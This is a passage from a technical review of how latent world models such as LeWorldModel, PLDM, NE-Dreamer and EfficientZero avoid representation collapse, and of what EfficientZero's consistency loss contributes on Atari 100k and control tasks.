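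LeWorldModel's penalty pushes the latent states in a batch towards an isotropic Gaussian distribution. Photographs differ in many ways, so an encoder that records mainly the photograph can satisfy this penalty and produce latent states with high rank. The photograph is also easy to predict because it is static. Plots of the latent states showed a tight cluster for each episode, even though the robot and cube had moved.

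The added loss removes the advantage of encoding the background photograph. It compares the predicted change in latent state with the changes leading to the true next frame and to six other frames from the same episode. These frames share one background, so they differ only in what moved. Frames with similar motion count as partly correct. On LIBERO-Object, where a robot handles objects in a cluttered scene and no attempt starts at its goal, this loss raised the success rate from 14% to 54%.

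Subtracting each episode's average latent state before calculating the spread and effective rank makes the rank check more informative. If this removes most of the variance, the latent states mainly encode which episode they came from. This failure is less likely when an agent learns a single Atari game with one fixed background than when it encounters many rooms or levels.

### Losing the effects of actions

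Latent states can also follow movement but fail to separate the results of different actions. In *AVL-JEPA*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by restoring 100 saved states of TwoRoom and running the same 12 action sequences from each. For every pair of sequences, they compared the distance between the predicted latent changes with the distance between the real changes in position. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted and real distances rank the pairs in the same order.

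They also asked which sequence the model expected to cause the largest change, and measured how far its real effect fell short of the largest one available:

| Model | Rank correlation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.346 | 15.2% |
| With an added action loss | 0.508 | 7.1% |
| Full AVL method | 0.531 | 6.1% |

The action loss trains a small network to recover the executed actions from the current latent state and the change that followed. The full method then trains the model to make the same predictions from slightly noisy images, while keeping the action loss.

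If the observations are varied, the latent states can have high rank even when the model makes nearly the same prediction for different actions. Ordinary rank checks don't detect this failure because they pool latent states without regard to the actions that led to them.

Qiao and colleagues next removed the directions along which the predictions varied most between action sequences. Removing five of them increased AVL's shortfall by 6.1 percentage points, while removing random directions increased it by less than 1.5. In LeWorldModel, removing the top 20 reduced the shortfall by 4.2 points, so the largest differences between its predictions were mostly irrelevant to where the agent would end up.

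The damage to planning was small on clean images. LeWorldModel succeeded in 88.4% of TwoRoom attempts, compared with 93.2% for AVL, and both succeeded in 96.0% of PushT attempts. When Qiao and colleagues added strong noise to the images, PushT success fell to 15.3% for LeWorldModel and 81.5% for AVL. Training on noisy images without the action loss gave 31.3%, and using the action loss without noisy images gave 10.0%, so the benefit came from combining them.

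When a model ranks actions badly, the cause may be the encoder or the dynamics function. To tell which, Min and colleagues replaced each predicted latent state with the encoding of the real outcome. In LeWorldModel, this raised the rank correlation between latent distance to the goal and physical error from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher and from 0.193 to 0.631 on PushT, so much of the problem on those tasks came from the predictions. On Cube, the correlation stayed near zero even with real outcomes, so better predictions alone would not have helped. Either the latent states lacked the necessary information, or the distance between them was the wrong measure of progress.

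## Preventing collapse with explicit penalties

With a stop-gradient, the collapsed solution still has the lowest possible loss, so the method works only if training never reaches it. The alternative is to add a penalty that is high whenever the latent states in a batch are too similar. The collapsed solution then no longer has the lowest loss, and the model can even use a trainable target.

In the earlier one-weight model, a trainable target and the best predictor give a consistency loss of $w^2(1-r^2)$, and training shrinks $w$ to zero. Now add the penalty $\mu\max(0,1-|w|)$, which is positive when the latent state's standard deviation, $|w|$, is below 1. For $w$ between 0 and 1,

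$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-2(1-r^2)\,w+\mu$$

When $w$ is near zero, the first term vanishes and the second does not, so $w$ grows even if the predictor is poor. With $\mu=1$, a feature with $r=0.9$ reaches its full size of 1, but one with $r=0.2$ stops at $1/1.92\approx0.52$. Keeping the feature with $r=0.2$ at full size requires a penalty weight $\mu$ of at least 1.92.

### Variance and covariance: VICReg and PLDM

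*VICReg* (2021) introduced two such penalties for image encoders. For a batch of latent states with $d$ numbers each, they are

$$V=\frac1d\sum_{j}\max\Big(0,\,1-\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_j)+0.0001}\Big),\qquad C=\frac1d\sum_{i\neq j}\operatorname{Cov}(z_i,z_j)^2$$

The variance penalty $V$ is positive when a number varies too little over the batch. The covariance penalty $C$ is positive when two numbers vary together.

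Take a batch with each of the four boards from the earlier example, where the counter's column $c$ and row $r$ are each −1 or 1:

| Encoder | Latent state | $V$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | $(c,\,r)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly collapsed | $(c+0.1r,\;c-0.1r)$ | 0 | 1.74 |
| Dimensional collapse | $(c,\,c)$ | 0 | 1.78 |
| Complete collapse | $(0,\,0)$ | 0.99 | 0 |

In complete collapse both variances are 0, so each square root is 0.01 and $V$ is 0.99. For $(c,c)$, the four products are each 1, so the covariance is their sum divided by $N-1=3$, or 4/3. The covariance penalty squares this, counts it for both orders of the pair and divides by $d=2$, which gives 1.78. Each penalty misses the failure that the other detects, so a model needs both. The covariance penalty also detects the near-collapse that had an almost perfect consistency loss.

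The square root in $V$ matters for training because the gradient of the variance fades as latent states converge, while the gradient of the standard deviation keeps its size until the spread is down to about 0.01. Both gradients are zero if all the states are exactly equal, but a randomly initialised encoder doesn't start with identical states.

PLDM, a world model that plans towards a goal image, adds these penalties to its prediction loss. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) lists seven terms in PLDM's loss, with six weights to tune. Besides the prediction loss and the two penalties above, the other four are versions of both penalties computed over time within one trajectory, a term that keeps successive latent states close, and a term that recovers the action from two successive states. The variance term over time penalises static collapse, in which the encoder records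 only a fixed background. When Maes and colleagues searched 256 combinations of weights, the best one had a weight of 18 for the batch variance, 12 for the batch covariance, and 0 for both the covariance over time and the action term.

### Redundancy reduction: Barlow Twins and NE-Dreamer

*Barlow Twins* (2021) combines matching and penalty in one loss. In a world model it compares a batch of predictions with a batch of targets through their correlations:

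$$L=\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\lambda\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the correlation over the batch between number $i$ of the prediction and number $j$ of the target. The first sum is lowest when each number in the prediction is perfectly correlated with its counterpart in the target, and the second when it is uncorrelated with all the other target numbers. A constant number correlates with nothing and adds 1 to the loss, while two copies of the same number add $2\lambda$. Rescaling the numbers doesn't change the loss, because it doesn't change their correlations. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) points out the main difference from VICReg, whose variance penalty is computed on one set of latent states at a time and doesn't measure how two sets agree.

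How much protection this gives depends on $\lambda$. Suppose the counter's row changes at random at every step. The encoder $(c,r)$ then has correlations of 1 for the column and 0 for the row, so its loss is 1. The encoder $(c,c)$ has four correlations of 1, so its loss is $2\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the encoder that drops the row has the lower loss.

*BarlowRL* (2023) brought Barlow Twins to reinforcement learning with little data. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) applied Barlow Twins to prediction over time. Its agent, NE-Dreamer, belongs to the Dreamer family of agents, which learn a world model from their own play and train a policy on sequences the model generates. Dreamer agents usually shape their latent states by reconstructing the screen. NE-Dreamer instead uses a transformer to predict the encoder's output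 for the next observation from the history of latent states and actions. The Barlow Twins loss compares this prediction with a detached target, so the agent uses both a stop-gradient and a penalty.

Bredis and colleagues tested NE-Dreamer on four navigation and memory tasks from DMLab Rooms, a set of first-person 3D environments. After 50 million steps, with five runs per task, NE-Dreamer had clearly higher returns than three other Dreamer agents of the same size, including DreamerV3, which reconstructs the screen, and R2-Dreamer, which applies Barlow Twins to the current observation instead of the next. On 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the agent moves simulated bodies, NE-Dreamer did about as well as DreamerV3 after a million steps.

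When Bredis and colleagues made the transformer match the present embedding instead of the next one, nearly all the gain on DMLab disappeared. Removing the transformer also reduced returns sharply, while removing the projector mainly slowed learning. These results are good evidence for predicting ahead, but they provide little evidence about collapse, because no run let the gradient through the target or replaced Barlow Twins with a loss that has no penalty. Either the stopped gradient or the penalty might have been enough to prevent collapse on its own.

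### Matching a Gaussian: SIGReg and LeWorldModel

SIGReg, the penalty in LeWorldModel, constrains the whole distribution of latent states and not just its variances and covariances. It pushes the batch towards an isotropic Gaussian, in which every number follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the others. Testing this directly in 192 dimensions is hard, so SIGReg tests many one-dimensional projections:

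1. Draw $M$ random directions of length 1 and project the latent states onto each. Direction $m$ gives a list of single numbers $h^{(m)}_1,\dots,h^{(m)}_N$.
2. For each list, average $e^{ith}$ over the batch. The result, as a function of $t$, is the list's characteristic function, which identifies its distribution. For a standard Gaussian it is $e^{-t^2/2}$.
3. Add up the squared gaps between the two functions over a range of $t$, with weights $w(t)$, and average over the directions:

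$$\text{SIGReg}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\int w(t)\,\Big|\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}e^{ith^{(m)}_n}-e^{-t^2/2}\Big|^2dt$$

By the Cramér–Wold theorem, a distribution that looks standard Gaussian along every direction is an isotropic Gaussian.

On the four boards at $t=1$, the Gaussian value is 0.607. A completely collapsed batch projects to 0 in every direction, so its average is 1 and its squared gap from the Gaussian value is 0.155. The healthy batch projects onto the first axis as −1 and 1, which gives an average of 0.540 and a squared gap of 0.004. The batch $(c,c)$ has the same gap on that axis, but all its states project to 0 along the diagonal $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, where its gap is 0.155, compared with 0.001 for the healthy batch. Checking random directions therefore detects dimensional collapse that checking each coordinate separately misses.

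LeWorldModel's loss is the squared prediction error plus 0.1 times SIGReg, computed along 1,024 directions. Training uses no stop-gradient or moving average. The model has about 15 million weights and learns from recorded images and actions. To plan, it samples 300 action sequences, unrolls each, and keeps the 30 whose final latent states are closest to the encoded goal image. It then samples new sequences around those 30 and repeats the process.

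On PushT, Maes and colleagues report 96% success for LeWorldModel over three training runs. PLDM reached 78%, and DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder pretrained on a large image collection, reached 92%. The number of directions hardly affected the result, so LeWorldModel has one loss weight to tune, compared with six for PLDM. LeWorldModel's success stayed above 80% for weights from 0.01 to 0.2 and fell sharply at 0.5.

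LeWorldModel has only one hyperparameter to tune in its loss, but other settings also affect its performance. Without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor during training, its success rate fell from 96% to 78%, the same as PLDM's. Halving the number of latent dimensions isn't safe either, since performance dropped when there were fewer than about 184.

LeWorldModel did worse than PLDM and DINO-WM on TwoRoom, the simplest task. Maes and colleagues suspect that SIGReg suits this task badly because it spreads a two-dimensional state over 192 dimensions. Yet a linear probe recovered the agent's position from LeWorldModel's latent states as well as from PLDM's, with a correlation of 0.996. The position information was therefore present, and something else went wrong in planning.

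### Distances between evenly spread latent states

Hauri, Buttaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Commute-Time-Preserving World Models for Planning*, blame the even spread itself. A planner that minimises the distance to a goal needs distances that reflect how long the journey takes. They measure this by the commute time, the expected number of steps that a random walk takes from one state to another and back:

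$$C(s,s')=\sum_k\frac{\big(u_k(s)-u_k(s')\big)^2}{\lambda_k}$$

The $u_k$ are features of the environment scaled to equal variance, and $\lambda_k$ is small for a feature that changes slowly. Suppose an agent changes rooms with probability 0.01 per step and changes sides within its room with probability 0.25. For a feature with two values, −1 and 1, $\lambda$ is twice the probability of a change, so it is 0.02 for the room and 0.5 for the side. A difference in room adds $4/0.02=200$ steps to the commute time, and a difference in side adds 8. An isotropic encoder gives both features the same variance, so both differences add the same amount to the squared distance, and the next room is no farther away in the planner's latent space than the other side of the current room.

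Their model replaces SIGReg with $-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\log|\Sigma|$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the determinant of the latent states' covariance matrix, the product of the variances along its independent directions. This penalty grows without limit as any direction collapses, but it doesn't require equal variances. The model also predicts the change in latent state instead of the next state, and a further term, with weight $\beta$, keeps predicted changes small. Along feature $k$ with variance $v$, the loss becomes

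$$\frac{2\beta}{1+\beta}\,\lambda_k v-\frac{\gamma}{2}\log v$$

which is lowest when $v$ is proportional to $1/\lambda_k$, exactly the scaling in the commute time. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a predictor at its optimum.

On a small graph with known commute times, squared latent distances explained 96% of their variation in the new model, 85% with VICReg and 38% with LeWorldModel. The distortion is therefore much worse with SIGReg than with VICReg. The success rates below are for goals 25 and 100 steps away:

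| Task | LeWorldModel, 25 | New model, 25 | LeWorldModel, 100 | New model, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 88.8% | 100% | 17.3% | 97.3% |
| Pointmaze | 68.5% | 100% | 28.2% | 99.2% |
| Reacher | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.0% | 98.8% |
| Cube | 64.8% | 90.7% | 61.7% | 74.5% |
| PushT | 91.5% | 89.3% | 15.3% | 26.2% |

The new penalty accounts for only part of the gain. Across four tasks with near goals, it raised the average success rate from 82.1% to 86.4%, and predicting changes raised the rate further to 91.6%.

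Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, objects more broadly that preventing collapse does not give distances any particular meaning, and that an ordinary distance is the same in both directions. A cup that slides and a cup that tips over look similar, but only the slide can be undone. Hu trained the same small encoder with a moving-average target, with VICReg and with LeWorldModel's loss, in four simulated environments that each contain an irreversible event. With a goal three steps away, VICReg and LeWorldModel succeeded in at least 96% of attempts in every environment. At the farthest goals, the three methods failed in 38 to 52% of attempts in the cup environment and in 41 to 76% on a grid with a cliff, mostly through irreversible events. Using exact predictions from the simulator barely changed the failure rates of VICReg and LeWorldModel, so their failures came from the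 distances rather than from prediction errors.

Hu's alternative trains the encoder to pick out, from a batch of candidates, a state that really came later in the same recording. It scores candidates with a directed distance:

$$d(x\to y)=\sum_i\max(0,\,y_i-x_i)$$

A constant encoder gives every state the same representation, so it can do no better than chance at distinguishing later states from others, and its loss is higher than that of an encoder that can distinguish them. No recording shows a tipped cup becoming upright again, so training makes the distance from tipped to upright large. Failures at the farthest goals fell to 0% with the cup and 1% at the cliff. When the same loss was used with an undirected distance, the latent states still did not collapse, but 33% of the cup attempts ended in an irreversible event. The experiments used 32×32-pixel images and data from random actions.

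### Replies that keep the penalty

The failures at distant goals don't show that SIGReg destroys information. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) left trained LeWorldModels unchanged and replaced only the distance used for planning. The new distance is the length of the shortest path through a graph that links the latent states of recorded observations to their nearest neighbours. On TwoRoom with goals 75 steps away, success rose from 27% to 95%. On Reacher at 100 steps it rose from 81% to 100%, and on PushT from 13% to 28%.

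According to You and colleagues, the latent states lie on a curved surface, where straight-line distance is reliable only between neighbours. This answers much of the commute-time objection, because the chain of neighbours still includes the slow route through the door. It doesn't answer Hu's objection, because the links between neighbours have no direction, as they acknowledge. They also took goals from episodes the model had trained on.

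Part of the problem may come from which step of a plan the planner scores. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang note that a planner may score a plan at its last step but execute only the first few steps before replanning. Scoring the plan at the step where execution stops fixed planning on PushT and TwoRoom.

Other researchers keep SIGReg and add what it lacks. In *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, Fu and Ning (2026) train the angles between changes in latent state to match the angles between the actions that caused them. This raised the success rate by up to 20 percentage points over LeWorldModel. *Temporal-Distance JEPA* addresses the problem of direction by adding a directed cost learned from the order of steps in recordings. An added loss may also be necessary when the latent states omit information,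 because a new distance measure cannot recover it. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) report that in fast-changing environments, models trained with SIGReg did not collapse but failed to represent key physical properties.

### From goal images to rewards

Most of this evidence comes from a different kind of agent than EfficientZero:

| | Data | Reward | Target | Protection against collapse | What planning uses |
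|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | own play | yes | detached | stop-gradient | predicted reward and value |
| NE-Dreamer | own play | yes | detached | stop-gradient and Barlow Twins | no search; a trained policy acts |
| PLDM | fixed recordings | no | trainable | variance and covariance | distance to the goal |
| LeWorldModel | fixed recordings | no | trainable | SIGReg | distance to the goal |

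TD-MPC2 belongs with the first two because it learns from reward. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a research platform for world models, describes TD-MPC2's target as a stop-gradient encoding of the next observation, which supports reading the target as detached.

The objections about distance mostly do not apply to EfficientZero. Its search never measures the distance from a latent state to a goal, and its value network can learn that the next room is far away even if the two rooms have similar latent states. The basic mechanism does carry over. Unlike the value and policy losses, a penalty computed from the latent states alone has the same effect whether rewards are frequent or absent.

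Hu directly compared penalties with a moving-average target, without rewards. With a decay rate of 0.99, the moving average left an effective rank of 1.6 out of 32 in one environment. At the cliff, its success rate with near goals was 11%, compared with 100% for each of the two penalties. Hu did not try other decay rates or a detached target. The result makes penalties reasonable to try in an agent with sparse rewards, but it is not evidence that they would improve EfficientZero.

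A value loss can also prevent collapse without a penalty if its targets are varied enough. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) treated later states in a recording as goals, so the number of steps to each goal gave an exact value. They trained the encoder and the dynamics function on these values alone, and the latent states did not collapse. Also training the model to match future latent states made its predictions far more accurate but lowered success. EfficientZero has only one goal, set by the game's reward, and when that reward is nearly always zero, its value targets vary much less than VPFlow's.

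Adding a penalty to EfficientZero would raise practical problems too. Maes and colleagues had to put a projection with batch normalization after their encoder, because the encoder's last layer rescales each latent state separately, which interfered with SIGReg. They also warn that SIGReg works less well when the data are simple and lack variety, as they may be in the first minutes of play in a game like Pong. None of these papers compares a penalty with EfficientZero's stop-gradient, or combines the two, in the same agent on Atari 100k.

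## What the loss adds when data are limited

Removing the consistency loss from EfficientZero cuts its mean score on Atari 100k by more than half. This result comes from the agent's creators, who used few runs and published some figures that contradict each other. However, the drop is much larger than these problems can explain. In small tasks without images, the loss has helped much less.

### EfficientZero without each of its changes

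Ye and colleagues removed EfficientZero's three main changes to MuZero one at a time and trained each reduced version on all 26 games. They also trained MuZero itself, with the settings they had chosen for EfficientZero. The last two columns count games from their published scores:

| Version | Mean | Median | Games below the full version | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 | – | 14 |
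| Without the consistency loss | 0.881 | 0.340 | 21 | 4 |
| Without the value prefix | 1.482 | 0.552 | 20 | 10 |
| Without the off-policy correction | 1.475 | 0.836 | 20 | 12 |
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 | 24 | 5 |

Each of the three changes helps in about the same number of games, but removing the consistency loss lowers the mean score the most, by 1.06, compared with 0.46 for the value prefix and 0.47 for the off-policy correction.

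These three drops add up to 1.99, but the full agent is only 1.38 ahead of MuZero. The changes must therefore depend on each other, so the drops are not separate shares of the improvement. Without the consistency loss, the other two changes seem to achieve little. That version has a higher mean than MuZero, but most of the difference comes from Breakout. Over the other 25 games, its mean is 0.59 and MuZero's is 0.52. One plausible reason is that both changes rely on unrolled latent states. The value-prefix network takes them as input, and the off-policy correction takes its values from a search through them, so poor states would weaken both changes.

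Ye and colleagues also say, without giving figures for these claims, that with more training data the consistency loss still speeds up learning considerably, the value prefix helps mainly at the start, and the off-policy correction becomes unnecessary.

### A few games drive the mean

Removing the consistency loss lowered scores in 21 games, left Freeway unchanged at 21.8, and raised scores in Alien, Battle Zone, Chopper Command and Private Eye. This contradicts the paper's appendix, which says the results without the loss are much poorer in all the environments. The four increases are at most 0.02 on the human-normalised scale, but some of the decreases are similarly small. Frostbite, for example, fell from 296.3 points to 248.8, a normalised difference of 0.01.

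The next table shows eight of the games. The last column is the normalised difference divided by 26, which is the amount each game takes off the mean:

| Game | Points with the loss | Points without | Normalised, with | Normalised, without | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 414.1 | 237.4 | 14.32 | 8.18 | 0.236 |
| Boxing | 52.7 | 6.1 | 4.38 | 0.50 | 0.149 |
| Demon Attack | 13,003.9 | 5,973.8 | 7.07 | 3.20 | 0.149 |
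| Asterix | 25,557.8 | 2,065.6 | 3.06 | 0.22 | 0.109 |
| Road Runner | 17,751.3 | 2,700.0 | 2.26 | 0.34 | 0.074 |
| Qbert | 13,781.9 | 5,340.7 | 1.02 | 0.39 | 0.024 |
| Ms. Pacman | 1,281.2 | 1,090.0 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| Alien | 808.5 | 961.3 | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.001 |

The first four games account for 61% of the drop in the mean, and Breakout alone for 22%. In these games, an agent that has learned the basic skill can score many times what the human tester did, so one good strategy can outweigh the results of a dozen harder games in the mean.

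The loss still helps when those games are excluded. Over the remaining 22 games, the mean is 0.99 with the loss and 0.49 without it. Discarding the six highest and six lowest scores of each version also limits the influence of extreme games, and the remaining 14 scores average 1.05 with the loss and 0.34 without it. The easy games therefore inflate the benefit in points, but the loss also helps in games of middling difficulty. In the hardest games, such as Private Eye and Seaquest, both versions score so far below the human score that the comparison means little.

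### The loss without image augmentation

EfficientZero shifts its images by up to four pixels and changes their intensity at random when it computes the consistency loss. These changes can improve an agent by themselves, so the ablation might partly have measured their effect. Ye and colleagues therefore trained the agent on eight games with the loss but without the image changes:

| Game | Full version | Without image changes | Without the consistency loss |
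|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,218.8 | 13,884.0 | 1,350.0 |
| Breakout | 388.8 | 365.2 | 12.0 |
| Demon Attack | 10,536.6 | 8,730.0 | 5,973.8 |
| Gopher | 2,828.8 | 1,823.8 | 1,155.0 |
| Pong | 19.8 | 13.9 | −8.5 |
| Qbert | 15,268.8 | 14,286.0 | 2,304.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,321.0 | 1,125.0 | 460.0 |
| Up N Down | 10,238.1 | 16,380.0 | 3,040.0 |

The normalised means over these games are 3.03 for the full version, 2.90 without the image changes and 0.61 without the loss. Without Breakout, the means are 1.54, 1.51 and 0.64. The loss therefore accounts for nearly all of the benefit.

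The image changes may still help a little. Without them, six of the eight scores fell, with Gopher's down by about a third. Large gains in Asterix and Up N Down offset these drops in the average, but scores in both games vary so much from run to run that the gains may be due to chance. SPR, by contrast, scored much lower without image changes.

### How reliable the figures are

The full agent's scores come from three training runs per game, each tested on 32 episodes. Some games varied widely. In Asterix, the three runs scored 18,422, 43,220 and 15,031 points. The average over all 26 games was steadier. Grouping the runs by their number gives these results:

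| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.92 | 1.99 | 1.92 |
| Median | 1.16 | 0.91 | 1.09 |

The median varies more because few games score close to it. In the second run, the agent's score on Up N Down fell below the human score, which alone brought the median under 1. The claim that EfficientZero beats the human tester in the median is therefore less secure than its mean suggests. Even the lowest of the three medians, though, is well above the 0.340 the agent reached without the consistency loss.

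This spread applies only to the full agent. The ablation tables give a single number for each game, so they don't show how much the reduced versions varied between runs.

The appendix also reports 95% confidence intervals for four measures: the mean, the median, the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of all the runs), and the optimality gap (the average shortfall from the human score). EfficientZero was significantly better than the earlier agents on all four. But the analysis does not include the version without the consistency loss, so it does not show what the loss contributed. It also uses three runs per game for EfficientZero and ten for nearly all the others, and three runs are very few for estimating an interval.

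The abstract and main table give a mean of 1.943 and a median of 1.090, but the results section gives 1.904 and 1.160. The second pair also appears in the abstract of the conference version by Ye and colleagues, so the figures in the results section probably predate a revision. The first pair matches the scores in the main table. For Qbert, the three runs average 14,448.5 points, but the main table gives 13,781.9. Correcting this would raise the median to 1.115 and hardly change the mean.

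The scores without the consistency loss are a more serious problem. In Breakout, the agent without the loss scores 237.4 in the 26-game ablation but 12.0 in the eight-game test. The eight-game test stopped after 100,000 training steps, while the main experiments ran for another 20,000 at a tenth of the learning rate. The extra training could explain the difference in Breakout. Yet in Demon Attack, Gopher, Seaquest and Up N Down, the scores without the loss are identical in both tables, while the full agent's scores differ in all eight games. Some of the agents without the loss in the 26-game ablation may therefore have stopped at 100,000 steps, which would exaggerate the benefit of the loss.

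Neither possibility overturns the result. If 12.0 is the right score for Breakout, the mean without the loss falls from 0.881 to 0.580, almost the same as MuZero's, and the median stays at 0.340. In the eight-game test, where all versions trained for 100,000 steps, the full agent's mean was five times that of the agent without the loss.

### Adding the loss to MuZero alone

Ye and colleagues tested the consistency loss only by removing it from an agent that kept their other two changes. *LightZero* (2023), the paper on OpenDILab's toolkit for agents that plan by tree search, instead tests adding only the loss to MuZero. It compares loss weights of 2 and 0, with five runs of each and all other settings the same. The loss improved learning in five of six Atari games and made little difference in Ms. Pacman.

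This is the best independent support for the loss, because a different team obtained it with different code. However, it consists of learning curves rather than Atari 100k benchmark scores, so it confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. EfficientZero's other changes helped less. Adding the value prefix to MuZero with the consistency loss improved results in only two of the six games. The LightZero team left the off-policy correction out of its main experiments because it was slow and seemed to help little.

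Gigglebit Studios' *EfficientZero Remastered*, another outside project, aimed to stabilise EfficientZero's training and released trained models. It shows that others can train the agent, but it is not an ablation, so it does not isolate the effect of the consistency loss.

### Images, vectors and boards

*LightZero* also tests the loss on three kinds of observation. In Pong the agent receives images. In LunarLander, where it lands a small spacecraft, it receives a short list of measurements, and in TicTacToe it receives the board as a grid. The figures are the cosine between the predicted and the encoded latent state, which is the consistency loss with its sign reversed:

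| | Pong | LunarLander | TicTacToe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.875 | 0.913 | 0.782 |
| After 400,000 steps | 0.973 | 0.971 | 0.678 |
| After 800,000 steps | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.662 |
| Effect of the loss on play | large benefit | slight benefit | slower early learning |

In TicTacToe, the match between prediction and encoding worsened during training, even though neighbouring boards differ in only one square. The team suspected that an unsuitable optimiser could let the loss interfere with the rest of learning. When it trained the agent using stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the version with the loss did learn more slowly at first, so adding the loss can slow learning as well as help it.

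Two studies from early 2021, before EfficientZero, tried a consistency loss in MuZero on small tasks. De Vries and colleagues used the squared distance between latent states, without extra heads. They tested it on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a reward at every step, and on MountainCar, where the reward comes only at the top of the hill.

On CartPole, MuZero solved the task in about 75% of runs, and adding the loss did not consistently improve on this at any weight. A weight of 0.1 did worse than both 0.01 and 1. On MountainCar, over ten runs, the agent with the loss learned faster than MuZero, but both reached the same final performance.

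They also tested the trained MountainCar models by showing the agent the true state only once every so many steps, so that it had to rely on its own predictions in between. All versions coped with gaps of ten steps. With gaps of up to 200 steps, the only agent that still solved the task had the consistency loss and a latent state of four numbers. This fits the purpose of the loss, but the test used a single run of each agent.

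Scholz, Weber and colleagues (2021) began the work in *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Internal State Representations through Self-Supervision* after MuZero performed poorly in their experiments, in which a robot learned to grasp objects from a few measurements. An older agent without a world model did much better. They added two losses to MuZero, one that reconstructs observations from unrolled latent states and a simple consistency loss. They report a significant improvement on OpenAI Gym tasks but credit the combination of the two losses, so the result is only indirect evidence for the consistency loss. Neither loss needs rewards, so they could also train the model before giving the agent a goal.

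Ye and colleagues attribute the mixed results of de Vries and colleagues to the type of observation. In CartPole and MountainCar, a few numbers describe the whole situation, so the encoder has little to learn. An Atari agent has to find the ball and the paddle among tens of thousands of pixels, and a single reward gives little information about where they are. The comparison of Pong with LunarLander supports this explanation.

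The amount of data may also matter. De Vries and colleagues trained on up to 800,000 steps of CartPole and four million steps of MountainCar, which is 8 and 40 times the Atari 100k budget, and both tasks are far simpler than any Atari game. With that much experience, MuZero's ordinary losses have more opportunity to train the model. No study has varied the amount of data and the type of observation separately, so we can't distinguish their effects.

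### Continuous control

Ye and colleagues also tried EfficientZero on three simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with images as input and 100,000 steps of experience. They divided each continuous action into five levels so that the tree search could handle it. The scores are averages over ten runs:

| Task | MuZero | EfficientZero |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 218.5 | 813 |
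| Reach a target with a two-joint arm | 493 | 952 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 542 | 942 |

The last column includes all three of EfficientZero's changes, and there is no ablation for these tasks. The gains therefore show only that the combination works outside Atari, not how much each change contributes.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) can choose continuous actions directly, by sampling a set of possible actions at each step and searching among them. It also estimates the value of old experience by searching with the current model. It uses the same consistency loss as EfficientZero, with the same weight and number of unrolled steps. When the observations are measurements instead of images, fully connected layers replace the convolutional ones and the latent state has 128 numbers.

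The agent learned 20 control tasks from measurements and the same 20 from images, with 50,000 to 200,000 steps per task and three runs each. The mean scores are:

| Agent | From measurements | From images |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | 723.2 | 726.1 |
| TD-MPC2 | 740.9 | – |
| DreamerV3 | 517.1 | 498.5 |
| SAC (no world model) | 552.0 | – |
| CURL (no world model) | – | 437.3 |
| DrQ-v2 (no world model) | – | 410.3 |

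The two best agents that learn from measurements both predict latent states, which suggests that a consistency loss can be useful without images. But the agents differ in many other ways, including how they plan and estimate values. Wang and colleagues tested replacements only for their search method and value targets, and never removed the consistency loss. Their results show that an agent with the loss can learn control tasks from little data, but not how much the loss contributes.

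### Atari 100k in 2026

EfficientZero is no longer the best agent on Atari 100k, but the agents that have overtaken it also predict latent states. EfficientZero V2 does so with the loss described above. BBF, a large agent without a world model for planning, uses SPR's version. Wang and colleagues report these scores:

| Agent | Mean | Median | Loss on predicted latent states |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | 2.428 | 1.286 | yes |
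| BBF | 2.247 | 0.917 | yes |
| EfficientZero | 1.945 | 1.090 | yes |
| DreamerV3 | 1.120 | 0.490 | no, reconstructs the screen |
| SPR | 0.704 | 0.415 | yes |

The first row contains some error, because the game scores that Wang and colleagues list for EfficientZero V2 give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, not 2.428 and 1.286. By those scores, EfficientZero V2 beat BBF in 16 of 26 games, but its higher mean depends on Asterix and Demon Attack. Without these two games, BBF has a slightly higher mean, 2.11 to 2.08.

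*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art. It compares its own agent, EMERALD, only with world-model agents that do not search ahead. EMERALD has a mean score of 1.34, and DIAMOND, the best of the others, has 1.46. A multi-task agent in *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reaches 1.104 with a single model for the whole benchmark. That paper also reports a score of 1.142 from rerunning STORM, another world-model agent, with the official code, compared with 1.27 for STORM in the EMERALD comparison. Differences of about 0.1 between agents therefore mean little unless the same team ran both.

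The loss seems to matter more in EfficientZero than in SPR. Adding it to Rainbow with image augmentation raised the mean score by 0.22, while removing it from EfficientZero lowered the mean score by 1.06. SPR uses its predicted states only to train the encoder, while EfficientZero also searches through them, so prediction errors can harm its performance more. Ye and colleagues make the same point in comparing the two agents, though no experiment has isolated the effect of the search.

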